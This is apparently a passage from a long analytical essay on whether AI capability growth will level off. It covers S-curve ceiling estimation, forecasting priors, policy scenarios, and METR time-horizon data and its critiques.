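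His other argument is that people write down too little about how objects fall, break and block one another for a model to learn it from text. A four-year-old has seen these things happen, and LeCun estimates that the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is roughly as much as all the text used to train the largest language models, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed systems that learn a *world model* by predicting how an abstract summary of a scene will change, and then use it to plan. He has since left Meta to found a company that builds such systems.

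In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, because he believed no text explains this. Within about a year, GPT-4 could answer such questions correctly. The example was well known by then, and one question is weak evidence about physical understanding in general, but LeCun himself had chosen it as something text could never teach. His broader prediction, that systems trained mainly on text will remain poor at acting in the physical world and that world models will overtake them, is still open. It is harder to test because models that also learn from images and video no longer fit his description of a text-trained system.

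Mathematics is a much harder test of the claim that current methods can't go beyond their training data, because a model can't have copied a proof that didn't exist. Besides the Navier–Stokes result, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In the same month, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One was to find an efficient method for linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints) in which the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

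In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It constructed spaces that are continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, as GeekRadar (2026) explains in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The main result has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language.

Experts had worked on these problems for decades without solving them. If the methods behind these systems have a ceiling in mathematical proof, it is above the level of most professional mathematicians. The prediction that AI would fail at unsolved problems was wrong in this field. That doesn't settle the survey's question, because AGI also has to do work whose results no program can check, and a method could level off there even after surpassing people at proofs.

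A defender of the 76% could also reply that these systems no longer use the approaches of early 2025. This reply has some merit, since developers have added much more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and teams of agents. But it is circular in the way Sood and Tellis complained about. If each success is credited to a new approach, no result could show that current approaches were enough. To be testable, the claim has to define a method by how it works, as LeCun does, and name a task the method will fail at.

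The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that convenes a panel of experts every five years, makes a narrower claim about scaling, or building AI with ever more compute and data. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel found scaling had driven the main advances of the past five years but was running into limits on data and compute, so progress was moving towards reasoning and using more compute when a model answers. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel considers new high-quality data scarce and the compute for frontier models too expensive, and expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more. Toby Walsh, who made the argument about halving improvements in 2016, was one of the panel's 12 members.

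The panel describes a change of method, although the headline about running out of road suggests a ceiling for AI. The change comes from the data term in the scaling law and from rising costs, which together imply that developers will get less from pretraining and shift their spending elsewhere. Smith reports that the panel also noted that few people had foreseen how far AI would come in five years, and that the next five should surprise us as much if the pace continues.

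They have certainly put more into reasoning, and that shift was well under way before the panel published in November. The evidence that pretraining is reaching its limit is weaker. OpenAI researchers credited GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, partly to new insights about pretraining, so pretraining was still improving alongside its supposed successor. Amodei also called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, which he would have had little reason to do if pretraining could bring few further gains.

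## Why early data cannot locate a ceiling, and how a forecast can allow for one

A chart of processor clock speeds drawn in 2003 would have shown an exponential rise, with no sign that it was about to end. Forecasters often try to find a ceiling by fitting an S-curve to the data so far and reading off the level where it flattens. These estimates are usually unreliable, because most of the information about a ceiling is in the later part of the curve.

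### The damping term

Sandberg and colleagues trace the difficulty to the damping term, H, in their formula for S-curves:

**dy/dt = k·H(y)·y**

H is the current percentage growth rate divided by the initial rate, k. It falls from 1 to 0 as the level y rises to the ceiling L. Early data are enough to estimate k, but they can't locate L, because H is close to 1 at that stage whatever the ceiling is. To find L, a forecaster has to know where H reaches 0, which happens at a level nobody has yet observed.

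Suppose a technology started at level 1 and would have reached 10 by now if it had no ceiling. On a logistic curve, it would have reached 9.91 with a ceiling of 1,000 and 9.17 with a ceiling of 100. Even the 8% shortfall in the second case is hard to notice, because a forecaster doesn't know the growth rate in advance. An exponential curve that grows about 4% more slowly stays within 3% of the curve with the ceiling of 100 throughout this period.

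With perfect data the ceiling would be easy to find, since three exact measurements determine a logistic curve. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the values of 1/y at three equally spaced dates, then

**1/L = (x₁x₃ − x₂²)/(x₁ + x₃ − 2x₂)**

With a ceiling of 100, the technology above would measure 1 at the start, 3.095 halfway through and 9.174 now, and the formula gives exactly 100. But few measures of technology are accurate to 2%. If the middle measurement is 2% too high, the formula gives a ceiling of about 55. If it is 2% too low, the formula gives about 1,400, and if it is 3% too low, it gives no ceiling.

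When early data cannot locate a ceiling, statisticians say the ceiling is not *practically identifiable*. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) explains that a quantity is *structurally* identifiable if unlimited perfect data would determine it, and *practically* identifiable if the data people actually have are good enough to do so. More observations, more accurate ones or outside knowledge can fix a practical failure, but a structural failure may require a different model.

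Some S-curves have the structural problem too. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), where "min" means the smaller of the two values. This damping term stays at exactly 1 until the level is half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to 0. They plot the curves for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four follow the same exponential curve until the level reaches 0.25, when the one with the lowest ceiling bends away. Even with infinitely many perfect measurements from below that level, a forecaster could not tell them apart.

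Such a curve also levels off with very little warning. It stops accelerating as soon as it departs from the exponential, and if it had been doubling every year, it reaches 90% of its ceiling about 19 months later.

Sudden damping is a concern even if that exact formula is wrong. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics with different settings, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. The groups differed in their immunity and in how long people took to become infectious. Case counts in the two epidemics were the same for 18 days and then diverged widely, because the early cases revealed little about the larger group. New products can have the same problem if the enthusiasts who buy first behave differently from everyone else. AI could have it too, if the tasks it has mastered so far differ in kind from those that remain.

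### Why fitted ceilings come out too low

S-curves fitted to early data also tend to place the slowdown too early. In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. The true inflection point was at about day 20. Until then, the fitted inflection point kept landing close to the day of the forecast, so the epidemic always seemed about to slow down.

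On a logistic curve the inflection point is at half the ceiling, so a fit that puts it at today's date also puts the ceiling at about twice today's level. That guess has a rough justification, since someone who knows only that the ceiling is above today's level might reasonably give even odds that it is more than twice as high. But an S-curve is near its bottom or top most of the time, so halfway up is one of the least likely positions for today's level. Sandberg and colleagues often found that the true ceiling was far above early estimates. They advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping sets in early.

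A close fit to past data does not make a forecast reliable. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from 4 to 20 March 2020. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the forecasts depended heavily on the last data point, and dropping the most recent days changed them more than dropping the earliest ones.

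Another early study, *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, estimated that the American epidemic would end at about 1.76 million cases, though it also warned that such forecasts are often futile. The United States passed that number around the start of June 2020 and eventually reported more than 100 million cases.

Oil is a harder case to explain away, because the data go back many decades and there certainly is a ceiling. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, so the total ever extracted must level off and yearly production must peak. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used this reasoning to predict that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970. World production did not peak on schedule, and Sandberg and colleagues chart a long series of later forecasts,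 many of them placing the peak just a few years ahead, while production kept growing. (Not all of these forecasts came from fitting S-curves.)

Even Hubbert's forecast for the United States held only temporarily, because he had found the limit of one way of extracting oil. Production fell for most of the four decades after its 1970 peak, until hydraulic fracturing let companies extract oil from shale. By 2018 it was above that peak.

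### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

The physicist Theodore Modis, who favors S-curves as forecasting tools, has probably fitted more of them than anyone else, by his own count between 15,000 and 20,000 by 2007. He and Alain Debecker fitted logistic curves to about 35,000 sets of simulated data with random errors added. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives their rule of thumb that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) puts the confidence at 95%.

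The rule is hard to apply because a forecaster can't tell whether the data cover half the curve without already knowing the ceiling. If a fit wrongly puts the ceiling at twice the present level, the data will appear to cover half the curve. The simulated data also came from true logistic curves, whereas a forecaster usually has to guess the shape.

Modis also found that every fitting program is biased towards low ceilings. The fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisy data make this worse. To correct for this, he fits the data several times with different weights, usually favouring recent points, and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. He told critics that this was within the expected error.

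A more serious example is in Modis's 2007 paper. He thought Microsoft could well be halfway through filling its market, and favoured a forecast in which its cumulative revenue followed an S-curve. That would have put yearly revenue near its peak, but by 2025 it was about three and a half times as high, after inflation. Modis had allowed for an exception if the company changed so much that it became a different "species", and a defender could say that cloud computing did this. But technologies change in this way all the time, so a forecast with that exception is little help in predicting how far they will go.

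In a later survey of forecasting methods, *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), Modis acknowledged that some researchers do not trust any estimate of a ceiling made before the curve's midpoint. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of predictions about AI, argues that the assumption of S-curve growth needs as much scrutiny as the exponential curves Modis criticises in the work of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

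Later data reveal much more about the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues describe an analysis of one S-shaped growth model in which early data revealed the growth rate but very little about the ceiling, while data from after the inflection point did the reverse. But by then, much of the growth a forecaster might have wanted to predict has already happened.

### Splitting the forecast in two

Sandberg and colleagues mainly recommend using knowledge from outside the growth curve. For example, an epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and the rules of chess guarantee a ceiling that no chart of ratings could establish. Researchers can also run one reinforcement-learning recipe many times to see where it levels off, but they can observe the history of AI as a whole only once.

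They tested the value of knowing the growth rate on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, using five noisy measurements from before the midpoint. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 without the growth rate and 1.04 with it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had assumed at the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, so they could have got the right answer without using the data.

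When outside knowledge doesn't settle where the ceiling is, a forecaster can still treat it as uncertain and work out the consequences:

**chance of reaching the target by a given date = chance that the ceiling is above the target × chance of arriving by that date if it is**

Suppose capability is 1 today, the target is 100, and the ceiling is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude between 1 and a million. It is then as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. The range contains six orders of magnitude, and two of them are below the target, so the chance of falling short is 2/6, or 33%. If capability later reaches 10 with no sign of slowing, the ceiling must be above 10. Five orders of magnitude remain, one of them below the target, so the chance of falling short drops to 20%. At level 50 it is 7%. In general, with present level y, target T and upper end U, the chance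 of falling short is

**ln(T/y)/ln(U/y)**

The result depends heavily on the *prior*, the range of ceilings the forecaster considered possible before looking at the growth data. The table gives the chance of falling short under three priors. The last column assumes even odds that the ceiling is more than twice the present level, whatever that level is.

| Present level | Ceiling up to 1 million | Ceiling up to 1,000 | Even odds of another doubling |
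|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 99% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 50 | 7% | 23% | 50% |

All three forecasters see the same data and become more optimistic as capability rises, but they still disagree at level 50. The data can't settle their disagreement until capability passes 100 or stops rising.

Past technologies can help to choose between priors. The number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about 25 times between 1972 and 2022. If each doubling had had only a 50% chance of happening, the chance of 25 in a row would have been about one in 34 million. A forecaster in 1972 who set the upper limit at a millionfold increase would also have been wrong. But chips are an extreme case, and people remember them because they kept improving. After the DC-3, the cruising speed of ordinary airliners rose only 2.7-fold before it stopped increasing. A sensible prior for a new technology should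 allow for both long-running growth and an early ceiling.

For AI, the argument from the brain is a good reason to exclude physical ceilings below human ability. A prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude still gives those ceilings weight, so it overstates the chance that physics will stop AI short of human ability. The argument doesn't exclude ceilings from a shrinking supply of research or from a method that nobody manages to replace.

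### What slowing would change

The figures in the table apply if nobody has seen growth slow down, and if growth would not slow before capability reached a ceiling. Steady growth would then rule out only the ceilings that capability has already passed.

Steady growth is stronger evidence against a low ceiling if growth slows before reaching the ceiling. Suppose growth always starts to slow at half the ceiling, as in Sandberg and colleagues' example. Steady growth at level 10 then rules out every ceiling below 20, and the chance of falling short under the widest prior is 15% instead of 20%. Steady growth at level 50 rules out every ceiling below 100, so the chance of falling short is zero.

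Visible slowing has the opposite effect. If the percentage growth rate at level 50 has fallen to half its initial value, a logistic curve would put the ceiling at 100, and 7% would be far too low. A forecaster should first check whether the inputs have slowed too, because growth can also halve when developers spend less on the technology.

### Dates when "never" is possible

The second part of the forecast is when capability would reach the target if the ceiling is high enough. Suppose capability follows a logistic curve from level 1 and initially doubles every year. Under the widest prior, the chance of reaching 100 is 56% within 7 years, 63% within 8 and 66% within 10. After that the chance barely rises, because it can never exceed 67%.

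If the upper end is 1,000, the technology has only a 33% chance of ever arriving, so the forecast has no median arrival date. A forecaster could still give a median for the cases in which the technology does arrive, and it would be less than eight years away. Quoting that date alone would be badly misleading, because the technology would most likely never arrive.

The chance that capability never reaches the target can also rise as time passes. If a forecaster with the widest prior knows only that capability has not reached 100 after eight years, the chance of "never" rises from 33% to 90%, because on this curve almost every technology that reaches the target does so quickly. On a curve that approaches its ceiling more slowly, a late arrival would remain more likely, so the same delay would be weaker evidence for "never".

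### How AI forecasts treat "never"

Most well-known AI forecasts give arrival dates without a separate probability that AI never arrives. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is an influential early example. She estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her anchors ranged from the roughly 10²⁴ operations that a brain performs while learning over a lifetime to about 10⁴¹ for all of evolution. She then estimated when developers could afford each amount.

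Cotra's forecast resembles the worked example, except that she spread her uncertainty over the height of the target instead of the ceiling. She gave about a 10% chance that the requirement exceeded all her anchors, and she assumed limits on how far spending could grow and how far chips and algorithms could improve. Her median was around 2050, with about an 80% chance of arrival by 2100. The other 20% grouped together arrival in the next century, arrival in the distant future and no arrival at all. Two years later she moved her median to about 2040.

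Surveys differ in whether they let experts answer "never". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom allowed that answer in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked 170 respondents for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. About 4% answered "never" for the 50% level and about 16% for the 90% level. Those who answered "never" for the 90% level must have thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would never arrive.

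In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. But the analysts fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a curve that always climbs to 100%, so someone who put a 30% chance on "never" would be treated as expecting a very late arrival. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which excludes a long halt by choice or by disaster.

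In an OECD working paper, Hobbs and colleagues treat a halt as one of four main scenarios. They illustrate the scenarios by extending the trend in AI's time horizon on software tasks, which was 137 minutes and doubling every seven months. Each scenario changes the doubling time in a different way, and together they cover the main types of growth curve. The table shows when the time horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours) in each scenario, if the first doubling takes seven months.

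| Scenario | Doubling time | Type of growth | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | Bounded | never | never |
| Slows | Each 30% longer than the last | Power law | 7.9 years | 23 years |
| Continues | Constant | Exponential | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| Accelerates | Each 10% shorter than the last | Hyperbolic | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |

Hobbs and colleagues end their projections at tasks of about a month, because they expect task length to be less useful as a measure beyond that. They are right not to take the last scenario literally over long periods, since its formula reaches infinity after 70 months. They also describe the 10% as fairly arbitrary.

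The stalling scenario puts the ceiling at twice the then-current level, as early S-curve fits tend to do. Hobbs and colleagues chose that figure as an illustration rather than fitting it to data, but it was also too low. Twice 137 minutes is about 4.6 hours, well below the 12 hours that METR measured in February 2026. This rules out a stall at that level but not at a higher one, and the OECD paper mentions that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. It is also difficult to locate a ceiling by fitting sigmoid curves directly to time horizons.

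The British Government Office for Science also includes a slowdown among its five scenarios for 2030. In that scenario, "Slow Burn", AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. The five scenarios fall into three groups, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, with no separate group for a complete halt.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adopts the four OECD scenarios and gives each a historical parallel. Airliner speeds stalled, the discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, Moore's law continued for five decades, and DNA sequencing accelerated. All four patterns occur, but people could reliably identify each one only after it had happened, unless they understood its cause. An engineer in the 1950s who knew how drag rises near the speed of sound had better reason to expect airliners to stop getting faster than someone who had only a chart of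 their speeds. The report concludes that researchers can't reliably predict where diminishing returns will limit AI progress.

Because the scenarios come without probabilities, planners have to supply their own. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the "slows" or "continues" scenario. Some expected slow progress until 2030 but human-level AI in later decades, while others doubted that AI would match people even over decades. Two experts could therefore agree about 2030 but disagree about whether AI will ever reach human level.

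## What the AI capability record of 2019 to 2026 shows about levelling off

METR's time horizons are the longest consistent record of AI ability, covering models released since 2019. People on both sides of the argument about whether AI progress will plateau use them as evidence.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI agent about six times on every task and checks for cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation then fits a curve linking each agent's chance of success to the human time:

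**p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1, the agent succeeds on a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon and on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

A two-hour task is one that a freelancer who had never seen the code could finish in two hours. Someone who works with that code every day might need much less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, unlike much paid work.

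METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The estimate depends on which period and tasks are included.

| Published | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
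| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent frontier models, with longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The change of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. It did so mainly because the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new tasks, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

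*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a figure of 3.6 months from the November update. This is also poor evidence of a slowdown from 89 days, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The evidence is stronger that growth has been faster since 2023 than since 2019, because METR found this on both the old tasks and the new ones.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers had recently begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. They could increase that spending very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as total computing power. The reasoning is sound, but no clear slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

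### Running out of hard tasks

A test with too few hard tasks can make measured progress level off even while AI capability keeps rising, and METR's test came close to doing this. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra notes that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so a better model had little room to score higher.

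Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme. Correcting it cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Had METR kept using the same tasks, later models would have scored close together near the top even if their abilities differed.

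*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, included much longer tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal, who cites The Information. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. A working week is about 40 hours, so the reported result is near the top of her range.

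Few long tasks have measured human times, because it is expensive to pay people to do them. In the January set, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the other 26. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

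This should be expected, because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the doubling time doesn't change. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if stronger professionals tend to take on the harder tasks and finish them unusually fast, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's line shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

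### An inflection point in June 2025?

The most direct case for levelling off is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. It fits a logistic curve to METR's old time-horizon estimates for 15 models that were at the frontier when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published, so on this reading growth had already stopped accelerating.

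The logistic curve also fitted better than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for the exponential, so it typically missed by about 5 minutes rather than 18.

METR had also fitted a logistic curve, which put the inflection point far in the future. METR considers such a curve a poor choice because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data can move the fitted ceiling enormously. Ge and colleagues reply that in the newer data the inflection point has already passed. They still call continued exponential growth plausible, and claim that the data support either that or a plateau.

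They also offer a mechanism. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of its base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, and a boost from learning to reason:

**horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)**

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The two multiply because reasoning helps a strong model much more than a weak one. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Reasoning was projected to pass its inflection point on 6 June 2026. After that, progress would flatten unless there was another breakthrough of similar size.

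Ge and colleagues fitted this model using three kinds of curve for its two parts. The mean squared error was 204 with S-curves, 512 with splines (flexible curves), and 2,875 with exponentials.

### What multiplied S-curves do

A theorem in the same paper explains how a series of S-curves could produce a record like METR's. Take k curves of equal steepness, with inflection points a distance α apart (α is at least 2), and multiply them:

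**f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)**

Here x is time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the standard logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Before the first inflection point, f grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kx). After the last one it lies between 1/4 and 1, so it can at most quadruple from there. In between, it is roughly

**exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)**

The percentage growth rate in this middle period is about k − x/α, which is close to the number of curves that have not yet flattened, so growth slows each time a curve flattens. Suppose three technologies each double ability every year in their early phase. Together they multiply it by eight each year at first, by four once one has flattened, and by two once two have. After the third flattens, ability hardly grows.

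METR's record shows the opposite pattern, with doubling times getting shorter. The theorem describes technologies that all grow from the start, but reasoning arrived late. The fitted model can allow for this because the boost from reasoning has no effect until reasoning exists. When technologies arrive at different times, the growth rate rises as a new one appears and falls as it matures. The theorem therefore shows that past growth could have come from separate advances that each run out, but it doesn't make METR's record more likely than a plain exponential would.

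Even so, its practical warning still holds. If progress has depended on one breakthrough after another, extending a straight line on METR's chart implicitly assumes that the next breakthrough will arrive on time.

### Testing the fit

The figures of 27 and 340 make the logistic curve look far better than it is. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they measured every error on the same models they used to fit the curves, and that with 15 models they had little choice. The logistic curve has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two, so the logistic should fit somewhat better even if growth were exponential.

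The unit of error matters more, because they squared the misses in minutes, which gives the newest models most of the weight. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, adds about 300 to the total squared error. A curve that put GPT-4's horizon at a tenth of METR's 5.4 minutes would add only 24. The fit therefore depends mostly on a handful of models from 2025, whose horizons happened to rise in nearly a straight line. METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, where a tenfold miss counts the same at any length. Comparing the two curves by their errors in minutes favours the one that was fitted to minimise those errors.

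The logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection date, so the ceiling is twice the curve's value on that date. METR's old estimates were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve should therefore have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

As a check, a logistic curve with the same inflection date, a ceiling of 210 minutes and early growth of 0.8% a day comes within about 10 minutes of METR's figure for each of the five models from 2025. But it gives GPT-4 a horizon of 19 seconds, about a seventeenth of what METR measured. A curve can therefore miss the early record by a large factor and still have a small error in minutes.

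Later models went far above 200 minutes, or about 3.3 hours.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.9 hours | 1.4 to 6.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | – |

METR published its first figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, before Ge and colleagues released their paper, but the figure's interval reaches well below the 3.3-hour ceiling, so it was only weak evidence against that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed about two weeks after the paper, and its whole interval lies above 3.3 hours. The change of tasks could account for some of this. If it raised the ceiling by 55%, as it raised GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling would be 5.2 hours, just under the bottom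 of Opus 4.6's interval. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is clearly above either ceiling.

The two-part model had a higher ceiling, and its projection stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend for longer, until about July 2026. Starting from 173 minutes in November 2025, that trend reaches about 6.4 hours by then. Reasoning would have been halfway to its limit and base ability presumably close to its own, so the horizon could roughly double from there, to about 13 hours, or a third of a working week.

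Ge and colleagues could answer that another breakthrough must have occurred, since their forecast applied only if there were none. They may be right, but they would need to identify the breakthrough and date it using evidence other than the horizons. Otherwise, no measurement could ever count against their model.

### Curves that fit equally well

One wrong prediction of a ceiling doesn't show that there is no ceiling. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's data up to GPT-5.2, giving each model an ability and each task a difficulty. It tests four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line (which corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fit the data about equally well.

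The forecasts differed widely. On average, AI would reach month-long tasks in September 2028 on the straight line, January 2028 on the power law and November 2027 on the quadratic. On the S-curve, it almost never reached them. The analyst also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but METR's data barely moved the estimate of that date from the prior, so the data could not locate a singularity any better than a ceiling.

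They were still somewhat informative. The power law allowed growth to be slower or faster than exponential, and the fit favoured faster growth. A commenter who works on METR's estimates pointed out that the straight line or a mild acceleration probably fits the models going back to 2019 best. That is evidence against a gradual slowdown over the whole period, but not against a sudden one at a level AI hasn't reached yet, for the reasons given in the last section.

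### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's record rests on a few hundred software tasks, so a second measure is useful. Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra and above the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score within days.

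At 14 points a year, a five-point rise would normally take about four months. One record is too little to establish an acceleration, though METR's assessment of Anthropic also used this kind of index, and Mowshowitz takes that assessment to show that the pace has doubled since October 2025. The index is, however, evidence against a general plateau in 2026. If horizons had kept rising only because METR changed its tasks, there would be no reason for scores on other tests to keep rising too.

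Many of the index's benchmarks share METR's main limitation, however. They consist of questions with answers that someone can mark right or wrong.

### Work that needs judgement

Models have improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the results. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and there could be a ceiling on AI capability in this kind of work that doesn't appear on METR's original chart.

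METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models graded arguments worse than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised by the weakness on open-ended tasks and welcomed the attempt to measure it.

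These results are some of the best evidence available for a plateau, because AI would need judgement to take over research. But they only show how well models performed at one point in time. A model scores zero if none of its designs is good enough, even if it got halfway to a useful one. A few years ago, models scored close to zero on many coding tests, then improved quickly. To find a plateau in judgement, METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models and see the scores stop rising at some level above zero.

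METR found similar exponential growth in domains outside software, although the horizons differed greatly. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work and not only whether it passed automatic tests. Those findings suggest that AI performance on messy work lags behind its performance on tidy work, but they don't show whether the lag stays constant.

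### Naam's comparison with real work

Ramez Naam, who doubts that AI's self-improvement loop can sustain itself, thinks the gap between benchmark results and real work is very large and growing. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes tasks for their own staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the horizons in these data with METR-style horizons, at 80% reliability, that he estimated from the same models' scores on the Epoch index. His estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

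His method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal horizon, about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate for Google's, about 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

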